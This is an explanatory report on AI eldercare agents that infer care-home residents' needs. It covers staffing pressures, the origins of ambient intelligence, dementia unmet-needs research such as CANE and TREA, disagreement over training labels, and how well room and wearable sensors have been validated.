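# Ambient intelligence in eldercare and the safety of acting on inferred needs

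## Care homes and agents that act without being asked

An eldercare agent is software, with or without a robot body, that infers what an older person needs and chooses how to meet that need. In a care home, it might detect that a resident has slept badly, eaten little or kept getting out of a chair, and then, without being asked, turn on a light, play music, offer a drink or call a nurse. This approach is part of ambient intelligence, a branch of computing in which a room or building senses and responds to the people in it without their having to operate anything.

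Care homes for older people in England had 333,590 residents in mid-May 2026, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Adult social care provider statistics, England* (2026), which counts only the 92.8% of providers that responded. Around 70% of residents aged 65 and over have dementia, a group of progressive conditions that damage memory, language and reasoning, according to a modelled estimate in Alzheimer's Society's *What we think about social care*. The rate is far lower in England's population as a whole, reaching up to 22% among people aged 85 and over, according to The King's Fund, a health policy charity. The Alzheimer's Society expects the number of people with dementia in the UK to grow from 982,000 to 1.4 million by 2040.

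Staff are scarce by comparison, above all at night. The official bulletin gives no count of staff on duty by shift, but a rough estimate of the time between checks is possible. The average home has 47 beds, according to *Caring Britain* (2026), a report from the commercial directory carehome.co.uk. At the national occupancy rate of 86%, that makes about 40 residents. If two care workers cover the night and each check takes five minutes (both figures are illustrative), one round takes 100 minutes even when nobody needs anything, and most residents are alone between checks. More staff would shorten the gap, but wages are already pushing up costs, and fees for residents who pay their own way rose by an average of 10% in the year to December 2025.

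The main attraction of automation is that sensors can cover all 40 rooms at once. Software can also draw on more digital records than it used to. By March 2026, an estimated 83.7% of England's care providers, including home-care agencies, kept digital care records, up from 76.8% a year earlier.

### Ambient intelligence, from the living room to the care home

The phrase "ambient intelligence" appears in *Script for Digital Living Room Conference Keynote* (1998), a draft speech that the electronics company Philips prepared for a conference in June 1998. The speech starts with three needs: writing a letter, which takes conscious effort; walking from place to place, which takes hardly any; and getting blood to the limbs, which the heart does without instructions. It argues that attention spent on a predictable need is wasted, so technology should anticipate needs instead of waiting for commands,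 and people should have to give instructions only as an exception.

This reasoning assumes that the need is predictable and that the person can step in when the prediction fails. Both assumptions are easy to accept in a living room. The writers admitted that anticipating what people need and want is hard, but they had little reason to worry about whether people could step in, since the people they had in mind could always pick up the remote control.

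The European Commission's advisers on information technology took up the idea soon afterwards. *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001), compiled for them with the help of 35 experts, contains four stories of daily life in the near future. Sadri (2011), in *Ambient Intelligence*, a survey of the field, credits the Commission with coining the term, but the Philips draft is almost three years older. The phrase may well have reached the Commission through Philips staff, since a Philips research executive, Martin Schuurmans, chaired the working group behind the scenarios.

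None of the four stories takes place in a care home. One older man appears at a metro station without his medicine, but he knows what he is missing and asks for it aloud. Ducatel and colleagues also listed conditions for public acceptance, including that ordinary people should stay in control and have an off-switch within reach.

Cook, Augusto and Jakkula (2009), in *Ambient intelligence*, compared an ambient intelligence system to an electronic butler that senses people and their surroundings, reasons about the data and selects actions for their benefit. They adopted a definition in which the environment supports people "proactively, but sensibly". Acting sensibly requires knowing what people want, and social scientists have criticised the field on this point. According to *AmI Innovation Narrative*, a preprint from Lancaster and Cardiff universities, the research still fails to identify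 people's wants and needs.

Geriatric care was an early application of ambient intelligence. In January 2007, the Santísima Trinidad residence in Salamanca, a home for up to 60 people with Alzheimer's disease, began using a system called GerAmi (Geriatric Ambient Intelligence). In *GerAmi*, Corchado, Bajo and Abraham (2008) report that residents and nurses wore bracelets with a radio chip, and readers above the doors detected where each person was. A program kept a file on each resident, covering things such as weight, diet, medication, toileting and exercise, with goals based on the doctors' treatment plans.

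Another program planned each nurse's working day. It found past plans for similar situations, adapted them to the time, rooms and equipment available, and sent the result to the nurse for review. It then stored the plans that had achieved the most for the resources they used. If a nurse set out with a resident's dinner and the resident was in a different room, the program revised the plan immediately.

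GerAmi organised the work of nurses. The treatment plan set out in advance what a resident needed at a given moment, so the system did not infer it. GerAmi affected residents most directly by controlling locks and alarms.

Corchado and colleagues tested the system with 30 residents over three months. Average time on indirect tasks, such as reports, monitoring and periodic visits, fell from 370 minutes to 250, with monitoring accounting for about half of the reduction. Interruptions to a nurse's plan fell from nine a day to seven as the software gained experience. The paper reports this as a 30% drop, though the figures give 22%. Nurses still provided the hands-on care. For the more dependent residents, toileting took 30 minutes on average and feeding 28, compared with eight and 18 for the others.

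The test was weak because the developers ran it themselves in one home, with no comparison home, and measured nurses' time but not whether residents were healthier or more comfortable. They present the saved time as time for talking and exercising with residents, but they also report that the home needed fewer nurses on duty at any given hour. A home under pressure from wage costs could use the whole saving to schedule fewer nurses, and residents would then get no more time with staff than before.

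### Call buttons, alerts and interventions

Technology in care homes falls into three kinds, according to how much judgement it takes over from people. The call button leaves all of it to them. A resident recognises that she needs something, remembers the button, reaches it and presses it, and a member of staff comes and finds out what is wrong. This works well for a resident with a broken hip and a clear mind. A resident with dementia can fail at any of those steps, and staff are then not alerted.

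With alert systems, the occupier doesn't have to press anything. In a trial by British Telecom and Liverpool City Council, which Sadri describes, 12 wireless sensors in each private home tracked movement, doors, temperature and toilet flushes. When the pattern gave cause for concern, the system phoned the occupier. If she said she was all right, speech recognition cancelled the alert; otherwise a message went to selected staff, who could look up the circumstances. The call is a simple way to filter out false alarms, but it relies on the occupier to judge her own condition and report it correctly.

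Alert systems are now in everyday use. *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes a scheme in Hefei that covers more than 600 older people living alone. If a door has not moved for 24 hours, a community worker receives a message, and family members, community workers and local officials share the follow-up. The scheme produces around a dozen alerts a day, or roughly one per household every 50 days. Some nursing homes in Shanghai use smart mattresses that monitor residents' health. A community centre in Hefei has a robot with cameras that analyses faces and small body movements and produces a report on a person's mental state. In all these cases, a person decides how to respond to the software's reports.

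Systems of the remaining kind choose an intervention and carry it out, and some already do so within a narrow range. The same article describes a powered leg brace, used mainly in elderly care facilities, that adds support as the wearer lifts a leg and reduces it when the wearer stops moving. The brace gives only one kind of help, and the wearer feels at once if the amount is wrong. A full eldercare agent has to work out which of several needs a person has and then choose from a wide range of responses. Xinhua mentions companion robots in Beijing but describes no product that does this. Its account relies on officials and manufacturers and gives no error rates, so it shows what exists but not how well any of it works.

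A single product can combine these functions. An agent that plays music to a restless resident may also call a nurse and respond to a button. A safety review should check, for each function, whether a person looks at the situation before anything happens to the resident.

### The steps from sensing to learning

Mrs Ellis, an invented resident, is 84 and has moderate dementia. She also has a swallowing disorder, so food or drink of the wrong texture can enter her airway. It is 3:10 pm. She has stood up from her chair three times in the past 20 minutes, and she left half her lunch uneaten. She has not pressed her call button and may not remember what it is for.

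She could be hungry. She could also need the toilet, be in pain, want company, or have had enough of sitting down. Whichever it is, she has an unmet need if she requires something for her health or wellbeing and is not getting it. Cook and colleagues divide the work of an ambient system into sensing, reasoning and acting. In a care home each of these covers more than one job, and it helps to separate them:

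1. Sense. A pressure pad registers that Mrs Ellis has left her chair, and a care worker enters the half-eaten lunch in the record. The agent turns such signals and entries into observations, which are statements about what happened, such as "stood up three times in 20 minutes".
2. Infer. The agent combines the observations with her care plan, the home's written record of her conditions, risks, preferences and agreed care. The result is an inferred need: an estimate, with a probability, of what lies behind her behaviour.
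3. Decide whether to act. The agent can also wait for more evidence or ask Mrs Ellis, and each of these has a price if she is in pain.
4. Choose an intervention. This can be anything from playing music to calling a nurse.
5. Keep within limits. A constraint holds whatever need the agent has inferred. If her care plan rules out a food, the agent must not offer it, however likely hunger seems.
6. Hand over to staff. Some situations call for a person, because the agent is too unsure, the risk is too high or the task needs hands.
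7. Record and learn. The agent stores what it did and how Mrs Ellis reacted, and uses this to adjust later estimates.

The numbering is a simplification, because limits apply at every step and not only at the fifth. There are also some signals a home should not collect, and some experiments it should not run on its residents for the sake of learning.

Each step relies on the result of the one before it, so an early mistake can carry through a series of reasonable decisions. If Mrs Ellis's lunch went back because it was cold, "ate half her lunch" is still true, but the agent may draw the wrong conclusion about her appetite. It may then report a need that is absent (a false alarm), overlook one that is present (a missed need), or do both, for example by responding to hunger she does not feel while overlooking her pain.

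### Why a wrong guess matters more here

Online shops infer needs too, and they are often wrong. In one of the scenarios by Ducatel and colleagues, a commuter named Carmen learns on her way to work that a Chardonnay she likes is on promotion, and she adds it to her order. If the software had been wrong about her taste, she would have ignored the message and lost a few seconds. Her lack of interest would also have been useful data for the software.

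Suppose the agent attributes Mrs Ellis's restlessness to hunger and a robot brings her a biscuit. She may not know that a machine has drawn a conclusion about her, so she can't dispute it. If she wanted the toilet, she may not find the words to say so. She may well eat the biscuit because it is there, and with her swallowing disorder she could choke on it. Unlike a bottle of wine that Carmen can send back, choking or an afternoon spent in pain can't be undone.

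A harmless-looking response can also do damage. Suppose the agent plays music and Mrs Ellis sits down again. If she was in pain, she probably still is, but she has stopped doing the one thing a passing care worker might have noticed. If the system had made the same wrong guess but only sent an alert, someone would have gone to check on her and might have seen from her face that she was in pain.

Defenders of such agents can fairly reply that staff also guess wrong, and that for much of the day no member of staff is in the room to guess. An agent that misreads Mrs Ellis one time in five (again an illustrative number) might still serve her better than an hour in which nobody attends to her. That depends on how much harm its mistakes do. An unwanted song does little harm, but the wrong food could kill her, so the agent cannot be judged only by its average rate of correct guesses, which counts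 both mistakes equally.

Ducatel and colleagues wanted ambient technology to be controllable by ordinary people, but also unobtrusive and often invisible. Carmen can have both, because she knows the system exists and can turn it off when it annoys her. Mrs Ellis does not know a system is there, so an off-switch gives her no control over it. Any protection from its mistakes has to come from other people, partly through the limits they set before the agent is switched on.

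## What residents need and how carers find out

An eldercare agent estimates needs, so its designers must first decide what counts as a need and who gets to say so. Health researchers distinguish an expressed need, which the person states herself, from a normative need, which a professional or relative believes she has. In *Addressing inequity in palliative care provision for older people living with multimorbidity*, Nicholson, Combes and colleagues (2022) applied this distinction to 28 studies of older people with several long-term conditions. The studies focused on physical needs, most often pain and function, but older people themselves often put social and practical needs first. Comparing expressed and normative needs is even harder in Mrs Ellis's case, because she may express a need only by standing up.

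### Behaviour in place of words

According to the unmet-needs account of dementia, which Jiska Cohen-Mansfield of Tel Aviv University has done much to develop, a person becomes less able both to say what she needs and to get it for herself as the disease advances. The need remains, and it may lead her to pace, shout or withdraw.

*Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms of Dementia as a Means of Communication* (Warren, 2022) reports that people with Alzheimer's disease still express emotion well into its late stages. Their faces or tone of voice can therefore convey distress when they can no longer speak. The paper also describes interviews with 48 staff in 18 long-term care facilities, who tended to treat behaviour as a symptom and to manage each crisis without considering what the behaviour meant. Residents became known as "the wanderer" or "the screamer". If such labels enter the care record,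 an agent that relies on the record will receive interpretations of behaviour instead of the observations it needs.

Some evidence points to physical causes. *Discomfort and agitation in older adults with dementia* reports that people in more discomfort were agitated more often. The link held for verbal agitation, such as complaining and screaming, and for non-aggressive movement. For aggression, the correlation was weak (0.23), and the study lacked the statistical power to confirm or rule out a link. Warren also cites an unpublished analysis of 3,566 cases by Dementia Support Australia, a national service, which identified pain as a contributing factor in 47% of cases and the carer's approach in 34%. These cases were already known to a support service, so the percentages may not apply to care-home residents in general.

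### Behaviour with other causes

The brain damage in dementia can also change behaviour directly. Warren's review lists disturbances in the serotonin system, inflammation and shrinkage of the hippocampus among the possible causes. Warren's later review, *BPSD reconsidered* (2023), describes how hard it is to distinguish behaviour caused by brain damage from a reasonable reaction to circumstances, and this gets harder as language fails. An agent will therefore raise some false alarms if it assumes a need behind every restless hour, and will miss needs if it attributes restlessness to the disease.

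A rival explanation is that people with dementia tolerate less stress. *Environmental Triggers of Specific Subtypes of Agitation in People With Dementia* outlines the "progressively lowered stress threshold" model, in which agitation begins when internal or external demands exceed what the person can bear, and this threshold falls over the course of the day. The two explanations can call for opposite responses, because a bored resident needs more going on around her and an overwhelmed one needs less.

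The COVID-19 restrictions were a rough natural test because they reduced stimulation for nursing-home residents without targeting particular individuals. In *Stimuli changes and challenging behavior in nursing homes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey with just under 200 respondents, 77% of practitioners saw challenging behaviour decrease in most residents with advanced dementia, and 64% saw less agitation. If boredom had been the main cause, agitation should have gone up. But 73% also saw more depressive behaviour and 69% more apathy. These are practitioners' impressions, not measurements, and they don't establish whether the quieter residents were any better off.

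More than one of these explanations can also be true at once. *Nonpharmacologic Interventions for Inappropriate Behaviors in Dementia* points out that a resident who finds ordinary noise overwhelming has an unmet need for quiet, and that different explanations may fit different behaviours in different people. Trials cannot easily separate them. In a trial of 78 people with moderate to severe dementia, summarised in *Current evidence of randomized clinical trials on hospice-eligible patients with agitation*, Kovach and colleagues scheduled activities to balance periods of high and low arousal. Agitation scores fell from 39.0 to 30.5 in the treated group and from 32.6 to 32.3 in the comparison group. The treated group started out more agitated, so part of its improvement may be a return to its usual level, but the result shows that agitation can fall after a programme that does not start from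 a list of unmet needs.

### The Camberwell Assessment of Need for the Elderly

Researchers often assess older people's needs with the Camberwell Assessment of Need for the Elderly (CANE), a structured interview covering 24 areas of life, including food, continence, mobility, company and money. The interviewer scores each area as no need (0), a met need (1), an unmet need (2) or unknown (9). A met need is a problem for which the person already receives suitable help. The interviewer can question the older person, a family carer and a member of staff, and then gives a separate rating that takes their answers into account.

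CANE measures whether a resident's ongoing care meets her needs, not how she is at a particular moment. If Mrs Ellis gets regular meals of the right texture, food counts as a met need, even if she is hungry at 3:10 pm. Pain has no separate area, so it has to be recorded under physical health or another heading. An agent can learn from CANE ratings what a resident generally lacks, but not why she has just stood up.

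#### In care homes

In *Needs in Nursing Homes and Their Relation with Cognitive and Functional Decline*, Ferreira, Dias and Fernandes (2016) assessed 175 residents of three nursing homes in northern Portugal. All but five had at least one unmet need, and the average was four. The most common unmet needs were in daytime activities (73.1% of residents), eyesight and hearing (67.4%), psychological distress (52.0%) and company (40.6%). No resident had an unmet need for food, and only one had an unmet need in continence. The homes seem to have met routine physical needs well but left many residents with little to do.

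The number of unmet needs had a correlation of 0.68 with depressive symptoms, but only 0.18 with behavioural and psychological symptoms such as agitation. The first correlation is partly due to overlap between the measures, since the CANE covers psychological distress. Because the survey was done at a single point in time, it also cannot show whether loneliness made residents depressed or depression made them withdraw. Even so, residents with the most unmet needs were often low in mood and only slightly more likely to behave in ways that attract attention. This should worry anyone designing an agent around movement sensors, because a resident who sits still all afternoon may need more than one who paces.

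The sample leaves out many of the people whose needs an agent would most have to guess. Ferreira and colleagues could not include 73 of the 248 residents, 62 of them because of advanced dementia, acute illness or loss of language. Only five participants had severe dementia, and some had no cognitive decline. The published ratings are the evaluator's alone, so they do not show how much residents and staff disagreed.

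#### At home

Miranda-Castillo, Woods and Orrell (2013), in *The needs of people with dementia living at home*, published the answers of people with dementia, family carers and professionals separately. They studied 152 people with dementia in north-east London, Cambridgeshire and Liverpool, of whom 125 could answer for themselves. Those who could reported an average of 1.2 unmet needs each. Family carers reported 2.1 and professionals 2.6, although the averages cover slightly different groups of people. The people with dementia most often named psychological distress, then daytime activities and company, and none named food.

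For the 125 people who answered, the professionals' ratings of the same individuals were often different:

| Area | Unmet need according to the person | Unmet need according to the professional | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime activities | 14.5% | 54.4% | 0.21 |
| Company | 12.8% | 41.6% | 0.37 |
| Psychological distress | 21.6% | 35.2% | 0.61 |
| Continence | 2.4% | 6.4% | 0.66 |
| Information | 12.8% | 9.6% | 0.50 |
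| Food | 0% | 5.6% | not calculated |

Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Miranda-Castillo and colleagues nevertheless called the agreement good in every area where they could calculate it, because they divided kappa by the highest value it could have reached given how often each side reported a need. For daytime activities, that maximum was only about 0.32. The adjustment is legitimate, but it leaves out that professionals reported the need almost four times as often, a difference that anyone choosing whose answers to give a machine has to consider.

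Professionals and family carers agreed much more closely, with a kappa of 0.76 for daytime activities and 0.87 for company. But the professionals made their ratings after hearing the carers, so the two sets of answers were not independent and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

The survey does not show why people with dementia report fewer needs. Some may not notice a problem or may forget it by the time of the interview, and others may be content with a quiet day that a professional considers empty. The survey also lacks the views of the 27 people who could not understand the questions, who were far more impaired than the rest.

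More recently, in *Identifying and Addressing Unmet Needs in Dementia*, Scharf, Michalowsky and colleagues (2025) used the CANE with 417 people with dementia in Germany, also living at home. The most frequent unmet needs were in memory, daytime activities, financial support, social contacts and psychological distress. People without a care grade, the German classification that gives access to long-term care benefits, had more than four times the odds of an unmet social need. Whether a need goes unmet therefore depends on the services a person receives as well as on their illness, and it would be a mistake to apply these frequencies to care homes, which provide meals and help with washing.

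### What lies behind agitation

The closest evidence on the needs behind residents' behaviour comes from Cohen-Mansfield's work in Maryland nursing homes. In *Which unmet needs contribute to behavior problems in persons with advanced dementia?* (Cohen-Mansfield, Dakheel-Ali and colleagues, 2015), research assistants and nursing assistants assessed 89 residents with several instruments. They identified an average of three unmet needs per resident, most commonly boredom or lack of sensory stimulation, loneliness, and lack of meaningful activity. Residents in discomfort showed more verbal agitation, such as complaining.

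Residents had an average of three needs, so the question "what does she need?" is slightly misleading, since Mrs Ellis may be bored, lonely and sore at once. The researchers also compared the informants' answers with independent ratings of pain, and estimated that both groups had missed a notable amount of pain and discomfort. Boredom may therefore rank first partly because people notice it more easily than pain.

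In a companion paper, *Sources of Discomfort in Persons with Dementia*, Cohen-Mansfield, Thein and colleagues (2015) checked for sources of discomfort directly. Research assistants observed 179 agitated residents for three minutes every half hour, 13 hours a day, over three days. To test for hunger, they offered food and watched whether the resident ate all of it without prompting. They also shook residents' hands to feel whether they were cold, and noted who had sat in the same place for more than two hours. They found at least one source of discomfort in 91% of residents, but the items that could rely on speech identified one in only 21%.

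The method has gaps that matter for Mrs Ellis. Assistants recorded a need for the toilet only if the resident asked, and the paper lists wordless signs as a later addition. The food test would be unsafe for her unless the food had the right texture. Agreement between raters was also modest. The totals from the two most active raters correlated at 0.51, though they observed on different shifts and discomfort can change between shifts.

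The researchers chose residents whom staff had described as agitated several times a day, so age and illness alone do not explain these figures. The findings are weaker evidence about quiet residents, or about someone like Mrs Ellis, who has been restless for 20 minutes.

### Treatment Routes for Exploring Agitation

Cohen-Mansfield turned the unmet-needs account into a working procedure called Treatment Routes for Exploring Agitation (TREA). It is the nearest human counterpart to what an eldercare agent is supposed to do, and it takes weeks. Cohen-Mansfield, Thein and colleagues (2012), in *Efficacy of Nonpharmacologic Interventions for Agitation in Advanced Dementia*, carried it out as follows:

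1. Observe the resident. A research assistant recorded agitation and mood for three minutes every half hour from 8 am to 9 pm, on three consecutive days. This gave about 69 observations per resident and showed which four hours of the day were worst.
2. Ask the people who know her. Relatives answered questions about her medical history, her sense of who she was and her social life. Nursing staff gave interviews, and a physician reported any pain, depression, delirium or akathisia, a restlessness that some drugs cause.
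3. Form a hypothesis. The researchers followed a decision tree to a likely unmet need, with separate trees for verbal agitation and for physical but non-aggressive agitation.
4. Match an intervention to the need and then to the person. For loneliness the options included conversation, family videos and a robotic animal. For boredom they included music, folding towels and going outdoors. For discomfort, an assistant might find a resident's glasses, ask for a toilet visit or a seat adjustment, or raise possible pain with the physician.
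5. Try it briefly. Over three weeks the assistants presented candidate activities and watched for changes in agitation, interest and pleasure.
6. Use what worked best, for two weeks, during the four worst hours of the day.

Staff in the control group of nursing-home units received only a talk about agitation, a kind of training that earlier research had found did not change practice. Eighty-nine residents who had TREA and 36 controls completed the trial. Average agitation fell from 8.76 to 2.08 with TREA and rose from 7.16 to 7.92 in the control group. The standardised effect was −0.91 (95% confidence interval −0.47 to −1.35), nearly twice the −0.49 found in the team's previous trial. Pleasure and interest rose, though pleasure remained low.

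A fall of about three-quarters is large, but several features of the trial may exaggerate it. The observers knew who was receiving TREA. An assistant who had not seen their ratings scored videos of 25 residents, and the two sets of scores agreed closely, but the paper does not say that this assistant was unaware of the treatment. The researchers also allocated whole homes or units to each group and then compared residents as individuals, which tends to make a result look more certain than it is. They did not follow residents after the two weeks. *Dementia-related agitation* cites a review of 160 studies in which activities and sensory interventions eased mild to moderate agitation at the time, but had no significant lasting benefit and no effect on severe agitation.

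The more important problem for an agent is that the trial did not separate the effect of identifying a resident's need from the effect of attention. Only the TREA group received regular attention from trained assistants. To find out whether identifying the need matters, a trial would have to give both groups equal attention and choose the activities at random for one of them. The brief tryouts in step 5 add to the uncertainty, because a resident may have liked something tried there even when the original hypothesis about their need was wrong.

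Simulated company, such as robotic animals and family videos, made up 27.2% of the trial's sessions, and conversation with an assistant made up 16.4%. Care such as toilet visits, repositioning and medical discussions made up 2.6%, and food or drink 1.8%. The trial is good evidence for offering agitated residents company and something to do, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone can reliably recognise hunger, pain or a full bladder.

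Cohen-Mansfield (2014) later examined who responded, and concluded that people at the lowest levels of functioning needed better methods and that homes had to remove staff-related barriers. The trial had relied on trained research assistants because most homes have nobody assigned to work out each resident's needs. Staff in ordinary homes use a looser version of the procedure. *Barriers and facilitators to care for agitation and/or aggression* lists checking basic needs first as a help to them, and having to find the right approach by trial and error as a hindrance.

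### No single correct answer to train on

Most machine-learning systems learn from examples labelled with the answer the system should give. A photograph of a cat is easy to label, but people can disagree about what a resident needs. Suppose Mrs Ellis stands up. She says she is fine, a care worker thinks she is bored, and her daughter says she gets up like that when her hip hurts. A developer who has to enter one need in a database would have to overrule at least one of them, though all three may be partly right.

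Residents, relatives and staff in care homes also disagree about needs. Miranda-Castillo and colleagues summarise research in which staff in residential homes reported more met needs and fewer unmet needs than relatives did, while residents reported fewer met needs than either group. But van der Ploeg (2013) calls the results of such comparisons mixed and cites one study in which people with dementia, staff and relatives largely agreed. Agreement would make labelling easier, but it would not prove the label right. In Maryland, for example, both groups of informants missed pain.

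In the ten cases where both a person with dementia and a carer completed the questionnaire, Scharf and colleagues used the carer's version, reasoning that people with dementia often report fewer needs. That rule is workable in a survey. If it were applied to an agent's training data, a relative's account would always override that of a resident who says she needs nothing, and the software would repeat that choice every day without anyone having argued for it. Whose wishes should prevail is partly a legal question.

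The choice of categories also affects which needs appear most common. *Developing a virtual reality for people with dementia in nursing homes* sorted the needs of 103 patients by the activities that relieved their symptoms. "Comfort" came first at 36.9% and "occupation" last at 6.8%, almost the reverse of Cohen-Mansfield's emphasis on boredom. But comfort here included taking a walk, eating snacks and holding hands. If Mrs Ellis calmed down during a walk with a care worker, one team could record her need as comfort, another as company and a third as physical activity.

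A better dataset would store each answer separately and record who gave it, when, and on what basis. It would allow several needs at once and accept "unknown" as an answer, as the CANE does. Developers could then report how often the agent agrees with residents, with relatives and with staff, instead of a single accuracy figure that doesn't show whose judgement they used. They should not drop residents' answers just because some residents cannot give any. Warren's 2023 review describes a questionnaire that people with dementia complete themselves, which performed acceptably with 95 people living at home.

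Pain needs a check, such as a separate clinical assessment, that does not depend on the people who usually report residents' needs. An agent trained on staff's answers will learn to overlook the pain that staff overlook. If developers then test it against the same answers, each missed need will count as a correct result.

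## From sensor signals to observations

The pressure pad in Mrs Ellis's chair measures only weight, so the software needs a rule for when to record that she has stood up. Suppose it records this whenever the weight disappears for more than three seconds. If she lifts herself off the seat for five seconds to relieve a sore hip, the software records that she stood up. A ten-second rule would exclude that movement, but it would also exclude an attempt to stand that failed after eight seconds. Whoever sets the rule decides what counts as an event before the agent estimates any need.

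García-Gutiérrez, Aparicio-Esteve and colleagues (2026) installed a monitoring system in a senior living residence and published its rules in *A Practical Case of Monitoring Older Adults Using mmWave Radar and UWB*. The system counts any 30 seconds of continuous presence in a bathroom as a visit. It sets bedtime as the last moment between 6 pm and midnight when the bedroom goes dark and stays dark for at least an hour. These rules are sensible, but the system could count a care worker's cleaning as a bathroom visit, and it may record no bedtime for a resident who sleeps with a lamp on.

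### What each sensor measures

A care home could draw on the following sources:

| Source | What it measures | Typical observation | What it cannot register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure pad in a bed or chair | Weight on the pad | "Left her bed at 2:14 am" | Who was on it, or why she got up |
| Sensor under a mattress | Small body movements, including heartbeat and breathing | "Woke four times" | Anything after she leaves the bed |
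| Door contact | Whether the door is open | "Bathroom door opened at 3:12 pm" | Who went through |
| Passive infrared sensor | Changes in heat as a person moves | "Movement in the bedroom" | A person who stays still |
| Radar | Radio waves reflected by the body | "Walking" or "breathing, not moving" | Facial expression and, with simple units, posture |
| Thermal array | Heat across a coarse grid | "Lying down" | Faces, and anything outside its narrow view |
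| Microphone | Sound | "Called out for ten minutes" | Silent distress |
| Camera | Light or, in a depth camera, distance | "Fell beside the bed" | Anything out of view |
| Wearable | Acceleration, pulse, skin conductance or position | "Walked for six minutes" | Anything while she is not wearing it |
| Care record | What staff notice and enter | "Ate half her lunch" | What nobody saw or wrote down |

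I-Connect007's *Radar, Bed Sensors Help Health Providers Detect Problems Early* describes a study that used four water-filled tubes under the mattress to record the ballistocardiogram, the slight mechanical effect of blood moving through the body with each heartbeat. The tubes also showed when people were in bed and for how long.

A radar unit sends out radio waves and analyses the echoes to find how far away a person is and how fast she is moving towards or away from it. In their review, *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care*, Kadem, Masri and colleagues (2025) report that millimetre-wave radar works in darkness and through clothing, and that some versions can pick up breathing and heartbeat. Such a unit can detect a resident who has sat motionless for an hour, whereas a passive infrared sensor would give the same reading as for an empty room.

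Microphones pick up more than speech. Kadem and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers measured the gait of ten older people from the sound of their footsteps. But older adults tend to reject microphones because they fear that someone will record their conversations.

Some wearables measure signs of stress. For example, electrodes in a sock can measure how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes when the nervous system responds to stress. Excitement has a similar effect, so the reading cannot show whether a resident is in pain or pleased to see her daughter.

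No device measures hunger or boredom, so the agent has to rely on traces such as an unfinished meal or several hours without movement. In *Dem@Home*, Andreadis, Stavropoulos and colleagues put sensors in the homes of four people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia who lived alone. The software recorded "made tea" when someone was in the kitchen, the kettle went on and off, and both a tea bag and a cup moved. A separate rule could flag a skipped lunch.

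Andreadis and colleagues checked the results against camera images. The system found 91% of bathroom visits, and 94% of the visits it reported were real. For cooking, the figures were 61% and 68%, partly because people broke off to do other things. Much of this evidence would be missing in a care home, where staff prepare the meals and residents seldom use the kettle. The main record of Mrs Ellis's appetite is the care worker's entry about her lunch.

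The sensor signals of boredom are even more ambiguous. A resident who has not moved for two hours may be bored, asleep, depressed, drowsy from medication or enjoying the view.

### How researchers have tested them

Kadem and colleagues found 48 studies published between 2015 and 2025 that met their criteria. Fifteen used wearables, 18 used sensors in the room or furniture, and 15 used both. Only 15 took place solely in institutions such as care homes; 22 concerned private homes and 11 covered both settings. Twenty-nine studies focused on technical development and validation, and the other 19 on how people experienced the technology or put it into practice.

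Most of the validated systems were tested on fewer than 20 participants, and most of the studies were feasibility trials lasting weeks or months. The review concludes that room sensors suit advanced dementia better than wearables because residents don't have to remember to wear a device or tolerate wearing it. That is plausible, but few of the studies compared the two directly. According to the review, serving dozens of residents at once, as a care home would need, is still an unsolved technical problem.

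Even careful validation can leave questions open. *Privacy-Preserving Ambient Sensing for Activities of Daily Living* (Mohammed, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nottingham Trent University and the company Integrated System Technologies, tested cheap sensors in a laboratory room arranged to resemble a home. A radar unit on the wall reported a person's position and speed. A thermal array on the ceiling produced a picture of 32 by 24 points, enough to show the outline of a body but not a face. One person carried out activities in six furniture layouts, which gave about 4.4 hours of recordings.

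The software had to distinguish moving from still, and then lying, sitting, standing and walking. Mohammed and colleagues scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of the software's detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1. Averaged over the categories in each task, the best results were:

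| Task | Radar | Thermal array | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving or still | 0.882 | 0.870 | 0.895 |
| Lying, sitting, standing or walking | 0.609 | 0.775 | 0.792 |

The radar did badly on posture because this unit discards most of the detail in the echoes, and a person's speed is close to zero whether they are lying, sitting or standing still. The thermal array records the shape of the body, but only in the part of the room beneath it. Combining the two sensors improved the posture scores slightly. The paper's conclusion calls the combined scores "significantly higher", but its statistical test did not establish an improvement over the thermal array alone (p = 0.19).

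Mohammed and colleagues suggest that one such radar could tell a care home whether a resident is in or out of bed. In their test, the radar distinguished movement from stillness, but a resident can lie still either in bed or on the floor. The radar's position readings might show which, but the experiment did not test this.

For Mrs Ellis, the most important moment is the change from sitting to standing. The researchers removed transitions they could not clearly categorize, and for the posture task they also dropped stretches of data that mixed several postures too evenly. This gives the software cleaner examples to learn from, but it makes the scores weak evidence of how reliably the sensors would detect her getting up.

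The team tested smart plugs separately, on 16 appliances in an office. Software recognised kettles, toasters, microwaves and laptops from their power use with an F1 of 0.977, but it had been trained on those same appliances. The team did not combine the plugs with the other sensors to recognise what a person was doing.

### From volunteers to frail residents

Mohammed and colleagues trained and tested their software on the same person. They describe the work as an initial validation and call for tests on people whose data was not used in training. Another radar system in the review by Kadem and colleagues was 93% accurate for the people it was trained on and 86% accurate for new users. Care homes regularly take in new residents, so they should expect accuracy closer to 86%, and even that assumes the new residents resemble the original users.

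Frail residents often move differently from healthy adults. They shuffle, lean on walking frames and need several attempts to get up. Kadem and colleagues cite research in which most activity trackers undercounted the steps of people who walked slowly, and devices worn on the ankle did much better than those on the wrist. Software trained on how healthy adults walk may therefore record an active resident as having hardly moved.

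Falls are the hardest case because researchers cannot ask frail people to fall. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* (Khanna, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 studies of technology to predict, detect or prevent falls in dementia. Six tested their devices only on healthy adults or students. In a test with seven healthy volunteers in their twenties, one wearable distinguished 35 staged falls from 70 other actions with 100% accuracy. A volunteer who drops onto a mat on cue produces a much clearer signal than a resident who slides slowly off her bed.

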